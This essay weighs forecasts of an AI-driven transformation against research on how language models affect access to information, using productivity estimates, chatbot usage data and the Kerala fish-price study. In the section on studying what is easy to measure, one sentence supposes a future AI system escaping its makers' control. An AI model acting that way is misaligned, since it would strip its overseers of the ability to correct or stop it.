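# Claims of an AI intelligence revolution, the evidence for them, and the case for studying access to information

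## What is claimed for AI and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a research field and, more loosely, the many kinds of computer program it has produced, from chess engines to translation software. Over the past few years, the heads of leading AI companies and some forecasters and economists have said that AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Other researchers think it is more useful to study how AI already affects people's access to information, advice and services. Both groups are talking mainly about one kind of program, the large language model.

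A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that engineers train on text. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable next time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the coming years, gives the example of a network early in training that completes "Pleased to meet" with "you". After training on roughly an internet's worth of text, the network has stored a great deal of knowledge, because knowledge helps it predict. Engineers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions. An agent is the same model allowed to act over many steps, such as by running code or browsing the web.

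In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes such a model more coolly, as a system that captures which word forms tend to follow which and repeatedly outputs likely next words. She suggests that people who see reasoning in the results may be misreading their own tests. Her description of the mechanism is fair, but it leaves open how much such a mechanism can do.

By December 2026, AI had achieved a good deal. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of the software tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. At the older pace it grows a little over threefold in a year,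 and at the newer pace eight to sixteen times. AI systems have also found thousands of unknown security holes in widely used software, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The public has taken up AI too, and Google's Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). However, METR's measure requires success only half the time, which is a low bar for reliability, and software tasks with a clear finish are an easier test than most jobs.

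### The claim in three parts

Many people who work on AI and its safety now hold three views together, which Williams distinguishes. Imminent recursive self-improvement is the view that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, so that progress compounds and speeds up dramatically. Imminent superintelligence is the view that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every mental task. Imminent transformation is the view that the world will change very soon after such systems arrive, rather than over decades as it did with electricity and the internet, and that a century of technological progress might fit into ten years. Williams calls these views together the "superintelligence perspective", though a plainer name is the intelligence-revolution claim.

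Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. A mathematical proof produced by an AI system is evidence of how capable the system is, but it provides little evidence about whether hospitals or building firms will work differently in five years. The full sequence is also less likely than any single step. For example, if self-improvement has a 50% chance of happening, superintelligence has a 50% chance of following self-improvement, and rapid transformation has a 50% chance of following superintelligence, then the whole sequence has a one in eight chance.

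Some people who run laboratories talk in these terms. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when he became its chair. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that in June 2026 he forecast an effect ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, arriving ten times as fast. At the time he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, in three to five years. By October he expected it in two to three. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" over the next decade. They added that dismissing this as just hype would be "a grave mistake".

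Economists have also made the comparison, though more cautiously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement, reproduced in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. They did not all sign for the same reason. In the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Daron Acemoglu of MIT talks about redirecting AI to benefit workers, while Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, says "We are driving in the fog". The signatures are good evidence that serious economists think the possibility is worth preparing for, but weaker evidence that those economists expect it.

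The contrasting view starts from what researchers can observe today, and is compatible with AI becoming much more powerful. Its holders treat a language model as a new way of getting at what other people know, as print and the search engine were before it. They ask who now gets answers, medical advice or legal documents that they would otherwise have gone without, and whether these do them any good. Ada Lovelace expressed a similar idea in an 1843 letter, which Bender quotes, about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Lovelace denied that the engine could originate anything and saw its use in "making available" what people already know. Her denial is harder to defend now that AI systems find new proofs, but her remark about making knowledge available could still serve as a research programme.

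### Hype, and who has reason to produce it

CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* reviews the literature and finds the word "hype" applied to plain enthusiasm, inflated company valuations and a collective mood of anticipation. Savannah Thais's *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) has the most useful definition for weighing claims. It defines hype as any statement about AI's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For a claim to have empirical support, researchers must be able to reproduce the result, the result must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording must fit what they measured. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test is not enough to support the claim that a model understands language.

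On this definition hype can turn out true, and sceptics can produce it too. Self-driving cars illustrate both points. Elon Musk of Tesla described the problem as almost solved in 2015, and in 2017 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that self-driving cars were achievable "right now", which they were not. By 2022 some commentators had concluded that the cars were "going nowhere", and in 2024 Thais still placed safe and reliable ones beyond the immediate horizon. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in select cities, so the people who wrote the technology off were wrong about where it was heading. Citing the operator Waymo, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) credits these taxis in *VET* with a better safety record than human drivers, although wide deployment has come much later than the enthusiasts promised.

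Sellers exaggerate to increase sales. According to Thais, researchers also have an incentive to exaggerate because private investors pay for much of the work and expect quick returns, which rewards anyone who overstates the speed and novelty of a result and plays down doubts about safety and reliability. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to get better figures for its marketing. Universities protect researchers only partly from this incentive, since many leading academics take company money. Anton Korinek, another organiser of the economists' statement, was on leave at Anthropic when it came out.

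Critics also have incentives. Morris argues that newspapers and social media amplify extreme and negative stories, so warnings of human extinction and charges that the whole field is a con both spread further than moderate forecasts. The extinction warnings also depend on AI being enormously powerful, which suits the companies selling it. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the catastrophe story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". Flat denial is less dramatic, but that doesn't make it better supported. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create" superintelligent AI. The sentence has no date or threshold, so it is as hard to check as the promises it responds to.

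Motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they cannot replace it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) holds that most predictions by AI insiders have been wrong and that working in the industry makes commentators less reliable. This view fits the case of self-driving cars, but it fits mathematics much less well. Williams points out that many well-informed people who don't work at AI companies also take the intelligence-revolution claim seriously.

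The earlier history of AI gives reason for caution about such claims. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Bender regards it as a marketing term from the start, a label for a mix of problems that had to appeal to a funder. Military and intelligence agencies then paid for much of the early research. Funders cut back sharply in the United States after the ALPAC report of 1966, and in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973. Both reports contrasted great enthusiasm with disappointing results. Researchers came to call such slumps AI winters, and Bender remarks that the name reflects the point of view of the people who lost the money. Work on translation, speech and planning continued through the winters, often without the AI label.

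This record is a good reason to begin with low expectations of any sweeping promise about AI. But it cannot settle the present case, because hundreds of millions of people now use AI products, and no AI in 1966 had nearly that many users.

### What makes a claim testable

A testable claim specifies an outcome, a threshold and a date, so that some possible observation would count against it. A claim about what AI causes also needs a way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other possible causes.

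A forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, shows how useful the first three are. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score by 2025. One did in July 2025. Unlikely things do occur, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a percentage forecast can still do much worse than another. A rival who had said 50% would have given about 22 times as much probability to what happened (0.5 divided by 0.023). A reader with no earlier reason to prefer either forecaster should then favour the rival by about 22 to 1 on that question. This calculation would be impossible for a forecaster who had only called AI overrated, because that claim gives no probability.

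Kokotajlo and his co-authors complain that claims about the future are "frustratingly vague", and tried to be more specific. In *AI 2027*, a fictional leading AI company improves its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without AI assistants, so one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. This forecast gives an outcome, a threshold and a date, but the comparison is hard to check because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI. The forecast for 2027 is looser, since the authors think events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in their story. That range may be honest, but it also means that far fewer observations could prove them wrong.

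Hassabis's forecast of AGI has a date, roughly October 2028 to October 2029, but there is no agreed list of tests for "all the cognitive abilities of the human mind", so people will be able to argue in 2030 about whether AGI has arrived. "Ten times the Industrial Revolution" has no unit. CFG collects some better thresholds that other authors have proposed for transformative AI. One is that AI should account for more than half of all wages worldwide, which economists could check, at least roughly. For its own analysis, CFG adopts the definition "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which is too vague to check. The economists' statement claims only that something unusual "could" happen, so it will still be true if nothing unusual has happened by 2036.

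The larger the claim, the harder it is to isolate AI's effect. Researchers can test an AI tool by giving it to some clinics and withholding it from others, but they have no second world economy without AI to compare with ours. For claims on that scale, they must rely on forecasts with dates attached and on breaks in long-term trends, and debate other possible causes.

The claim "AI will transform medicine" cannot be refuted because it does not specify which part of medicine will change, by how much or by when. A testable version would be that, by the end of 2028, a trial will show that adults with high blood pressure whose clinics offer them an AI adviser have, after six months, an average systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) at least 5 millimetres of mercury lower than similar adults who receive ordinary care alone. This is a much smaller claim than the original, but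 a larger one could also be tested if it specified an outcome, a number and a date.

### How to measure an effect

Suppose researchers test the blood-pressure claim on 2,000 patients. The figures that follow are invented to show how the measurements work.

In a randomised trial, a computer picks 1,000 patients at random whose clinics will offer them the adviser, and the other 1,000 get ordinary care. Random selection spreads age, diet, income and willpower about evenly over the two groups, along with traits that nobody recorded. Apart from chance variation, any later difference between the groups is then due to the offer.

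Take-up is the share of people who use what someone offers them. If 400 of the 1,000 patients ever open the adviser, take-up is 40%.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, including those who never used the adviser. If blood pressure falls by an average of 7 points among patients with the offer and 5 among the rest, the effect is 2 points. Provided that an unused offer does nothing, the 400 users account for the whole difference, and the average effect on them is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points. The claim has failed because it was about the offer, even though the adviser did what its makers hoped for the people who used it. A health service deciding whether to buy the adviser for everyone needs the 2-point figure, while a patient deciding whether to open it would rather know the 5-point one. The researchers should not compare the 400 users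 with the 600 who ignored the offer, since people who use an adviser are probably also more diligent about taking their pills.

The size of the trial determines whether it could have shown the claim to be wrong. If individual changes in pressure typically vary by about 15 points around their average (the standard deviation), a trial with groups of 1,000 can measure the effect to within about 1.3 points either way, at 95% confidence. The result of 2 points then rules out the promised 5. With groups of 50, the margin is nearly 6 points, and the same result would be compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The result also may not hold for other patients or other software. Thais gives the example of a disease-prediction tool, trained on medical images from one hospital, that may not work in another.

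A before-and-after comparison has no second group. A clinic introduces the adviser, measures its patients again six months later, and finds a fall of 7 points. In the example, 5 of those points would have come without the adviser. Patients often enter treatment just after an unusually high reading, and the next reading tends to be lower with or without treatment. Such comparisons are cheap and sometimes the only kind available, but the change they attribute to AI includes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

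Researchers must also choose what to count. A process measure records how the work went, such as the number of errors in the clinic's notes. An outcome measure records what resulted, such as how many patients had a stroke. Process measures are attractive because they respond sooner and need fewer patients, but an improvement in one may never benefit patients. Morris mentions one reason, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job takes 1 − p + p/s of its former time. Suppose a drug takes twelve years from first idea to approval, with three spent finding a promising molecule and nine on trials in patients and the regulator's review. AI that makes the search ten times faster would cut the total to about nine years and four months.

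## The argument for studying AI as an information technology

The case for studying how AI affects access to information starts from history. Earlier inventions for storing and rearranging what people have written, above all print, changed societies deeply and left some people better off and others worse off. Language models are the newest of these inventions. Researchers should begin with their effects because it is already possible to observe who uses them and what results, which nobody can yet do for a superintelligence.

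### Libraries, markets and language models

The fullest version of the case is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist published in *Science* that March. They compare large models with two families of older inventions. Writing, print and internet search let people use what others have recorded. Markets and bureaucracies condense detailed information into summaries simple enough to act on. A copper buyer, for example, doesn't need to know about mines or shipping, because the price already reflects them. But such summaries leave things out. A market price omits the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

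On this account, a language model does both jobs. A person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on millions of earlier letter writers, and on the workers whom AI companies pay to rate the model's drafts. The model can also rearrange what it has stored, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language, though it loses detail in the process. Because training rewards matching the data well on average, models tend to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare ones. Researchers can check this, for example by comparing a model's answers about common and rare diseases. Farrell and his co-authors leave open whether the same tendency will make culture more uniform, as Max Weber feared bureaucracy would, or whether engineers will find ways to bring out the variety in the training data.

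History also suggests that AI will create conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it. The two groups need each other, as writers and publishers do, but each profits when the other's contribution is cheap. This conflict has already hurt local newspapers and academic journals online. Large models intensify it because they process nearly everything at once and a few companies own them. With earlier technologies, people eventually built institutions to limit the damage, such as libel law and peer review for print and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues therefore want social scientists and computer scientists to study together who gains and loses from AI, and whether it will support or undermine the institutions through which people discover things.

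They also held that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that more data and computing power would not change this. That claim looks weaker now that companies sell models as agents that carry out long tasks, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The questions about ownership and distortion still matter, because if a printing press could write its own books, it would matter even more who owned it. Another weakness is that the comparison gives no estimate of how large the effects are. They count both print and Wikipedia as cultural technologies, but say that print played an important part in the French Revolution while Wikipedia may have limited effects. Finding out which of them AI resembles would require measuring its effects.

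### Acemoglu's proposal

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, approaches information through the study of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that he expects AI to add only about 0.55% to total factor productivity over ten years. Acemoglu thinks a different kind of tool could do much more. Electricians, nurses and teachers work on problems that vary from case to case, and to solve them they need, in words that MIT Sloan quotes, "real-time, context-dependent and reliable information". If AI could reliably give an electrician the information she needs about a grid fault she has never seen before, she could repair it herself.

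The difficult part of providing information is fitting it to a person's circumstances. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge about shares and bonds but must also consider her own income, her plans and how much risk she can bear. A book can supply the general knowledge cheaply, but until recently, applying it to one person's situation usually took another person's time.

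Acemoglu has described the tool he wants at least twice. In slides, Acemoglu (2023) asked for language models that give reliability scores and accurate sources, and that let people question their reasoning. He also suggested having two models check each other. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that workers need a tool that "reliably understands and distills the best research", isn't swayed by the worst, fits its answer to the user's context and "allows you to interrogate it". Researchers could test each of these features separately. However, Acemoglu doesn't specify how low a tool's error rate must be, so two people could disagree about whether the same chatbot meets his description.

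Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that AI advisers are worth building even if AI might soon do the whole job, because a machine working alone must be nearly flawless, whereas an adviser can be useful long before that. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnoses without making any itself. Of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides an untrained person through every step. Another reads the diagnostic data and the mechanic's notes and recommends tests, but relies on a trained mechanic to use it. Both tools supply information and might get the aircraft flying again, but the first makes the mechanic's training less valuable and the second makes it more valuable. The tools are hypothetical, so the example shows only that design could make this difference.

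In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarises his main point, that expertise is valuable partly because not everyone has it. A tool that gives every householder an electrician's knowledge is good for householders but bad for electricians.

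Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of the economists' statement, formalises a similar idea in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025). The model assumes that people consult a chatbot when they don't know an answer but expect that it is publicly available. If differences in pay come from differences in knowledge, the model predicts higher average consumption, lower wages for the best paid, and lower GDP. GDP can fall while consumption rises because a person who drafts her own contract with a chatbot still gets a contract but doesn't pay a lawyer, so there is no sale to count in GDP.

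Acemoglu and his co-authors partly anticipate this. They treat technology that levels expertise as a separate category, and say that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. "Better information for workers" is therefore too broad a goal. A study of a tool that levels expertise should measure the pay of workers who already had the knowledge, as well as the performance of those who lacked it. It should also run for some time, because the MIT Stone Center points out that people add to the general stock of knowledge as they learn. If they stop learning because a tool gives them the answer, later tools may have less knowledge to draw on.

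### What people ask chatbots

The best evidence on how people use chatbots comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) follows the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read users' messages. A language model sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgments on a separate set of conversations.

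The economist David Deming, one of the co-authors, reports in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane…* (2025) that 28.3% of messages sought practical guidance, including 10.2% for tutoring, while 28.1% asked for help with writing and 21.3% sought information. Programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, far less than press coverage of AI companions would suggest. More than half of the writing requests were for editing, translating or otherwise changing text that the user supplied. Information-seeking was growing quickly, from 14% to 24% of use, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

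The researchers classified 49% of messages as "asking" (for information or advice), 40% as "doing" (having the chatbot produce something) and 11% as "expressing". About 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

A year later the order had changed little. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, guidance, writing and information-seeking still lead, and images and other media have risen to 7.8%. Its main figure compares use at work with use outside work, not use over time, as the title might suggest. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. All these data leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports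 that use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries, and that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English.

These figures support the view of chatbots as an information technology, at least for the general public. But they measure take-up, and most of the people who produced them worked for the seller. A message asking for a recipe counts the same whether the user would otherwise have found one in ten seconds or not at all. To find an effect on access to information, researchers have to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

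### Fish prices in Kerala

Economists have measured such an effect well for an older technology. In the 1990s, sardine fishermen in northern Kerala, India, sold their catch each morning at markets on the beach. They could not learn prices while at sea and had too little time and fuel to try several markets, so nearly all of them sold at their home beach. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish, while twenty-seven buyers within fifteen kilometres were about to go home without any fish.

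Robert Jensen describes that morning in *The Digital Provide* (2007). His survey covered 300 boats at fifteen markets every week from 1996 to 2001. During those years, phone companies built towers near the coast, with a signal that reached more than twenty kilometres out to sea. One region got coverage in early 1997, the next in mid-1998 and the last in mid-2000. Fishermen began to phone several markets from their boats and then sail to the one with the best price.

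Phones reached the three regions at different times, which avoids many of the problems of a simple before-and-after comparison. If better roads or richer customers had evened out prices along the whole coast, prices would have converged in all three regions at once. Jensen found that they converged in each region soon after phones arrived there, while regions still waiting for coverage showed no such change. Another cause could explain this pattern only if it also took effect in each region at about the time phones arrived.

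Jensen measured price differences by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of prices across markets divided by their average. It fell from 60–70% before phones to 15% or less afterwards. Fishermen had been throwing away 5–8% of the daily catch, and with phones they threw away practically none. Their profits rose by about 8% on average, while the price to consumers fell by about 4%.

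Sellers and buyers both gained because fish that used to rot were sold instead. Suppose a boat catches 100 kilos and has costs of 70 rupees (an invented figure). Without a phone, it sells 94 kilos at one rupee each and makes a profit of 24 rupees. With a phone, it sells all 100 kilos at 0.96 rupees each and makes 26 rupees, about 8% more.

Jensen's study is limited because it covered only three regions and phone companies chose where to build first. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell went back to the state's fishing communities for *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013), and argued that the result depended on local conditions that did not hold everywhere. For example, a fisherman who has borrowed from an auctioneer may have to sell through him even if buyers at another beach are paying more. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten (2012) offered farmers in randomly chosen villages in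 Maharashtra a free text-message service with crop prices and weather, and found no significant effect on the prices they received. This evidence counts against treating Jensen's result as a general law about phones and poverty, though it doesn't overturn what he measured.

### Winner's warning

Two decades earlier, the political theorist Langdon Winner had given a reason to expect such mixed results. In "Mythinformation", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he attacked the belief that computers and easy access to information would automatically produce a better and more equal world. He identified four assumptions behind it: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access therefore spreads power more evenly. Winner disputed all four. He argued that people can know a great deal about a decision and have no say in it.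 A home computer, he joked, makes its owner a match for the National Security Agency about as much as a hang-glider makes one a match for the air force. He thought those who already have money and position are usually best placed to exploit a new machine.

The Kerala case is consistent with his argument. The fishermen already owned or worked on boats and could reach other beaches where buyers would pay them, so they lacked only information about prices. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her eviction is unlawful may still lack the money or time to fight it, or a court that will hear her case soon enough. Researchers who study access to AI should therefore record what else people need before they can use an answer.

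Winner's point about power also applies to whoever supplies the answers. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, note that few organisations besides large companies can afford to build and run these models. They add that even a well-meaning owner could come under pressure from an autocratic government. A billion people could get better answers while control of those answers passes to a handful of firms, and a study of the answers alone would miss that change in control.

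### Chatbots judge as well as inform

Chatbots give advice, such as whether to change jobs, and write documents, such as resignation letters. A library catalogue does neither, so "information" may seem too narrow a term for what chatbots provide. The usage figures support this objection. Deming found that making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second among work-related messages in every occupational group with enough data to compare.

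But people have always got information and judgment from the same source, such as a doctor. The effects of access to information include changes in what people decide and in the services they obtain. Researchers can test advice in trials, as they test drugs, and medical researchers have done so, including at Chinese hospitals. This reply is weaker for agents that work unattended. When an agent writes a company's software overnight, it may do so without anyone learning or deciding anything. Economists can study that as automation, without a theory of information.

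### Models that create knowledge

If AI can discover things nobody knew, a theory about access to existing knowledge leaves out AI's most important product. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) distinguishes between models that share knowledge and models that create it. Knowledge-sharing models learned mainly from human judgment, so they rarely go beyond what some expert could have told the user. Knowledge-creating models also learn from real-world tests, such as running a program to see whether it is faster, and can therefore go beyond what humans know. Cunningham sees the two types as ends of a continuum, with the industry moving toward knowledge creation, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 support his view.

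The two kinds of model should show different patterns of use. When a model shares existing knowledge, one query gets most of what an expert would say, and further queries add little. Use should be highest among people who are new to a job or working outside their own field, such as lawyers asking about medicine and doctors asking about law. When a model produces new knowledge, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) on a single problem, and the owner of a discovery has good reason to keep it exclusive.

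Cunningham sketches a small economy to show what follows. Each of L people has one unit of labour and knows some recipes for producing the only good. The person with the best recipe hires everyone else, and competition forces her to pay them what they could produce with the second-best. If the best recipe uses c₁ units of labour per unit of the good, and the second-best uses c₂, then

output = L/c₁

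profit = (L − 1)(1/c₁ − 1/c₂)

Suppose 101 people each supply one unit of labour. The best recipe needs half a unit of labour per unit of output, and the second-best needs a whole unit. One person owns the best recipe and employs the other 100. Total output is 202. The employees get 1 each, and the owner makes a profit of 100 from their work. If everyone learns the best recipe from a chatbot, output stays at 202, but the profit disappears and each person gets 2. If AI instead finds a recipe that needs only a quarter of a unit, and the same owner keeps it secret, output doubles to 404 and her profit rises to 300, but the employees still get 1 each.

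The model is deliberately simple. Sharing adds nothing to output only because the owner could already put everyone to work with her recipe. Cunningham treats knowledge that a person can apply only to her own labour as a separate case. Sharing that kind of knowledge can also raise output, as it did in Kerala, where it kept fish from going to waste. Still, the recipe example answers much of the objection, because it makes access to new knowledge a larger question than access to old knowledge. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2026 that licensing and "outcome-based pricing" would "share in the value created" as AI moves into areas such as drug discovery. Studies of access can help answer who gets the resulting drugs and at what price, but not how many discoveries AI makes or how fast.

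### Studying only what is easy to measure

Critics can object that researchers who count chatbot messages while companies try to build superintelligence are studying what is easier to measure and may miss the more important question. A trial with 2,000 patients gives no information about whether a future system will escape its makers' control, and if that happened, it would matter more than all the blood-pressure results combined.

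The problem extends to measuring AI's progress. *How much has discovery accelerated*, a review of public data from August 2026, observes that most science can't be judged with a single number, and that the fields that can are generally those where answers are easy to check. Such data will therefore show progress most clearly in fields like mathematics and software, and much less clearly in biology. Farrell and his co-authors write that talk of superintelligence "actively distracts" from real problems, but they offer no evidence that work on superintelligence has reduced work on those problems.

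Part of this objection can be answered well. How easy something is to measure depends on how hard people have tried to measure it. Nobody had figures on wasted sardines until Jensen's surveyors visited the beaches every week for almost five years. Present effects are also relevant to the largest claims, since the prediction that AI will transform the world within years depends on how quickly hospitals, courts and farms adopt the AI that already exists. But an average over ordinary years cannot show that a rare catastrophe is unlikely, so people who study access to information should not offer reassurance about that risk.

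### Whether language models suit the purpose

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender object from the opposite side, arguing that language models are a poor way to look for information. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) responded to proposals from Google for search systems that would answer questions directly, as an expert would. Its technical argument starts from Bender's view that such models only predict words. On this view, they have no access to meaning and so cannot reason, and any correct sum they produce is a lucky recombination of their training data. Shah and Bender also saw no evidence that users had asked for such a system.

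Both points are now harder to defend. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and models' new proofs are hard to explain if models cannot reason. Yet a model that can prove theorems may still misreport a source. Many chatbots now search the web and summarise what they find, which Mitra and colleagues liken to the children's game of telephone, where errors creep in as a message is passed along. They doubt that many users click through to check, and auditors have begun to test how often AI search gets its sources wrong.

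Shah and Bender's other argument has lasted better. People search to look things up, but also to learn and investigate. Someone who asks how tall Mount Fuji is wants a number, but someone who asks how to prepare for climbing it may be better off reading several accounts, noticing who wrote them and coming across a danger she hadn't thought to ask about. A direct answer saves her that work, but she misses what she would have learned from it.

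*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) supports this with seven experiments on 10,462 people. Those who learned about a topic from a model's summary gained shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web links, even when the core facts were the same. Some of this evidence comes from participants' own reports of what they had learned. The experiments also do not show how a summary compares with no help at all, which may be the real alternative for an electrician on a roof.

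Shallower knowledge defeats the purpose for a pupil, but the electrician may not mind it if the repair holds. How well a tool serves either of them depends on its design and on what the user is trying to do. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender complain that their field is rushing ahead with language models without enough study of how people would use them. Their doubts about these models are therefore also a reason to study that use.

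## Forecasts of economic growth and what the figures show

Growth forecasts are among the easier parts of the intelligence-revolution claim to test, because government statisticians already publish the figures needed to check them. The forecasts differ widely. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would make the US economy about 0.66% more productive over ten years. Other researchers have asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, which would make it almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

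### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's forecast is for total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot explain by more labour or capital and use as a measure of technical progress. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) sets out his method in full. He treats the economy as a long list of tasks and estimates how many of them AI will affect and how much money that will save.

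The estimate has four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists. AI could in principle help with tasks that make up 20% of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. On these tasks it saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of what the tasks produce. So:

share of tasks affected = 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%

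average cost saving = 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%

productivity gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The share of tasks is small partly because Acemoglu leaves out work that involves much contact with the physical world, such as construction and cleaning, and work that is centrally social, such as psychiatry.

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 justifies the last multiplication. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. If tasks that cost 4.6% of output become 14.4% cheaper, they free 0.66% of the economy's resources for other uses. People will also buy more of whatever has become cheaper, but for a small change this adds very little, because they were already spending their money so that the last dollar did about as much good in one place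 as in another. A large change also alters the shares, so the calculation can be badly wrong. It also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new drugs and new kinds of service.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments behind the 27% mostly tested easy tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. He expects AI to save less on hard tasks, where the right answer depends on context and it may take a long time to learn whether an answer was right. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate to about 0.53%, which is equivalent to reducing the average saving from 14.4% to 11.5%. He gave a similar forecast in June 2026, when he told Lichtenberg that firms would profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term and that this would add 1% to 1.5% to GDP. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in equipment to use the new technology.

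Total factor productivity grew by about 2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown by about 0.5% a year since the 1980s, according to Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*. On his estimate, ten years of AI would raise productivity about as much as sixteen months of growth at the recent rate. He calls this "nothing to sneer at" but not transformative.

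The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, put different numbers into much the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider three scenarios for the years to 2030.

| Estimate | Work AI could affect | Part of that work where AI is used | Saving on it | Labour share | Productivity gain |
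|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek, modest scenario | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek, substantial scenario | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek, extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Korinek and his co-authors express savings as logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means costs fall by 55%. Their totals come from a fuller model and differ slightly from the product of the four inputs.

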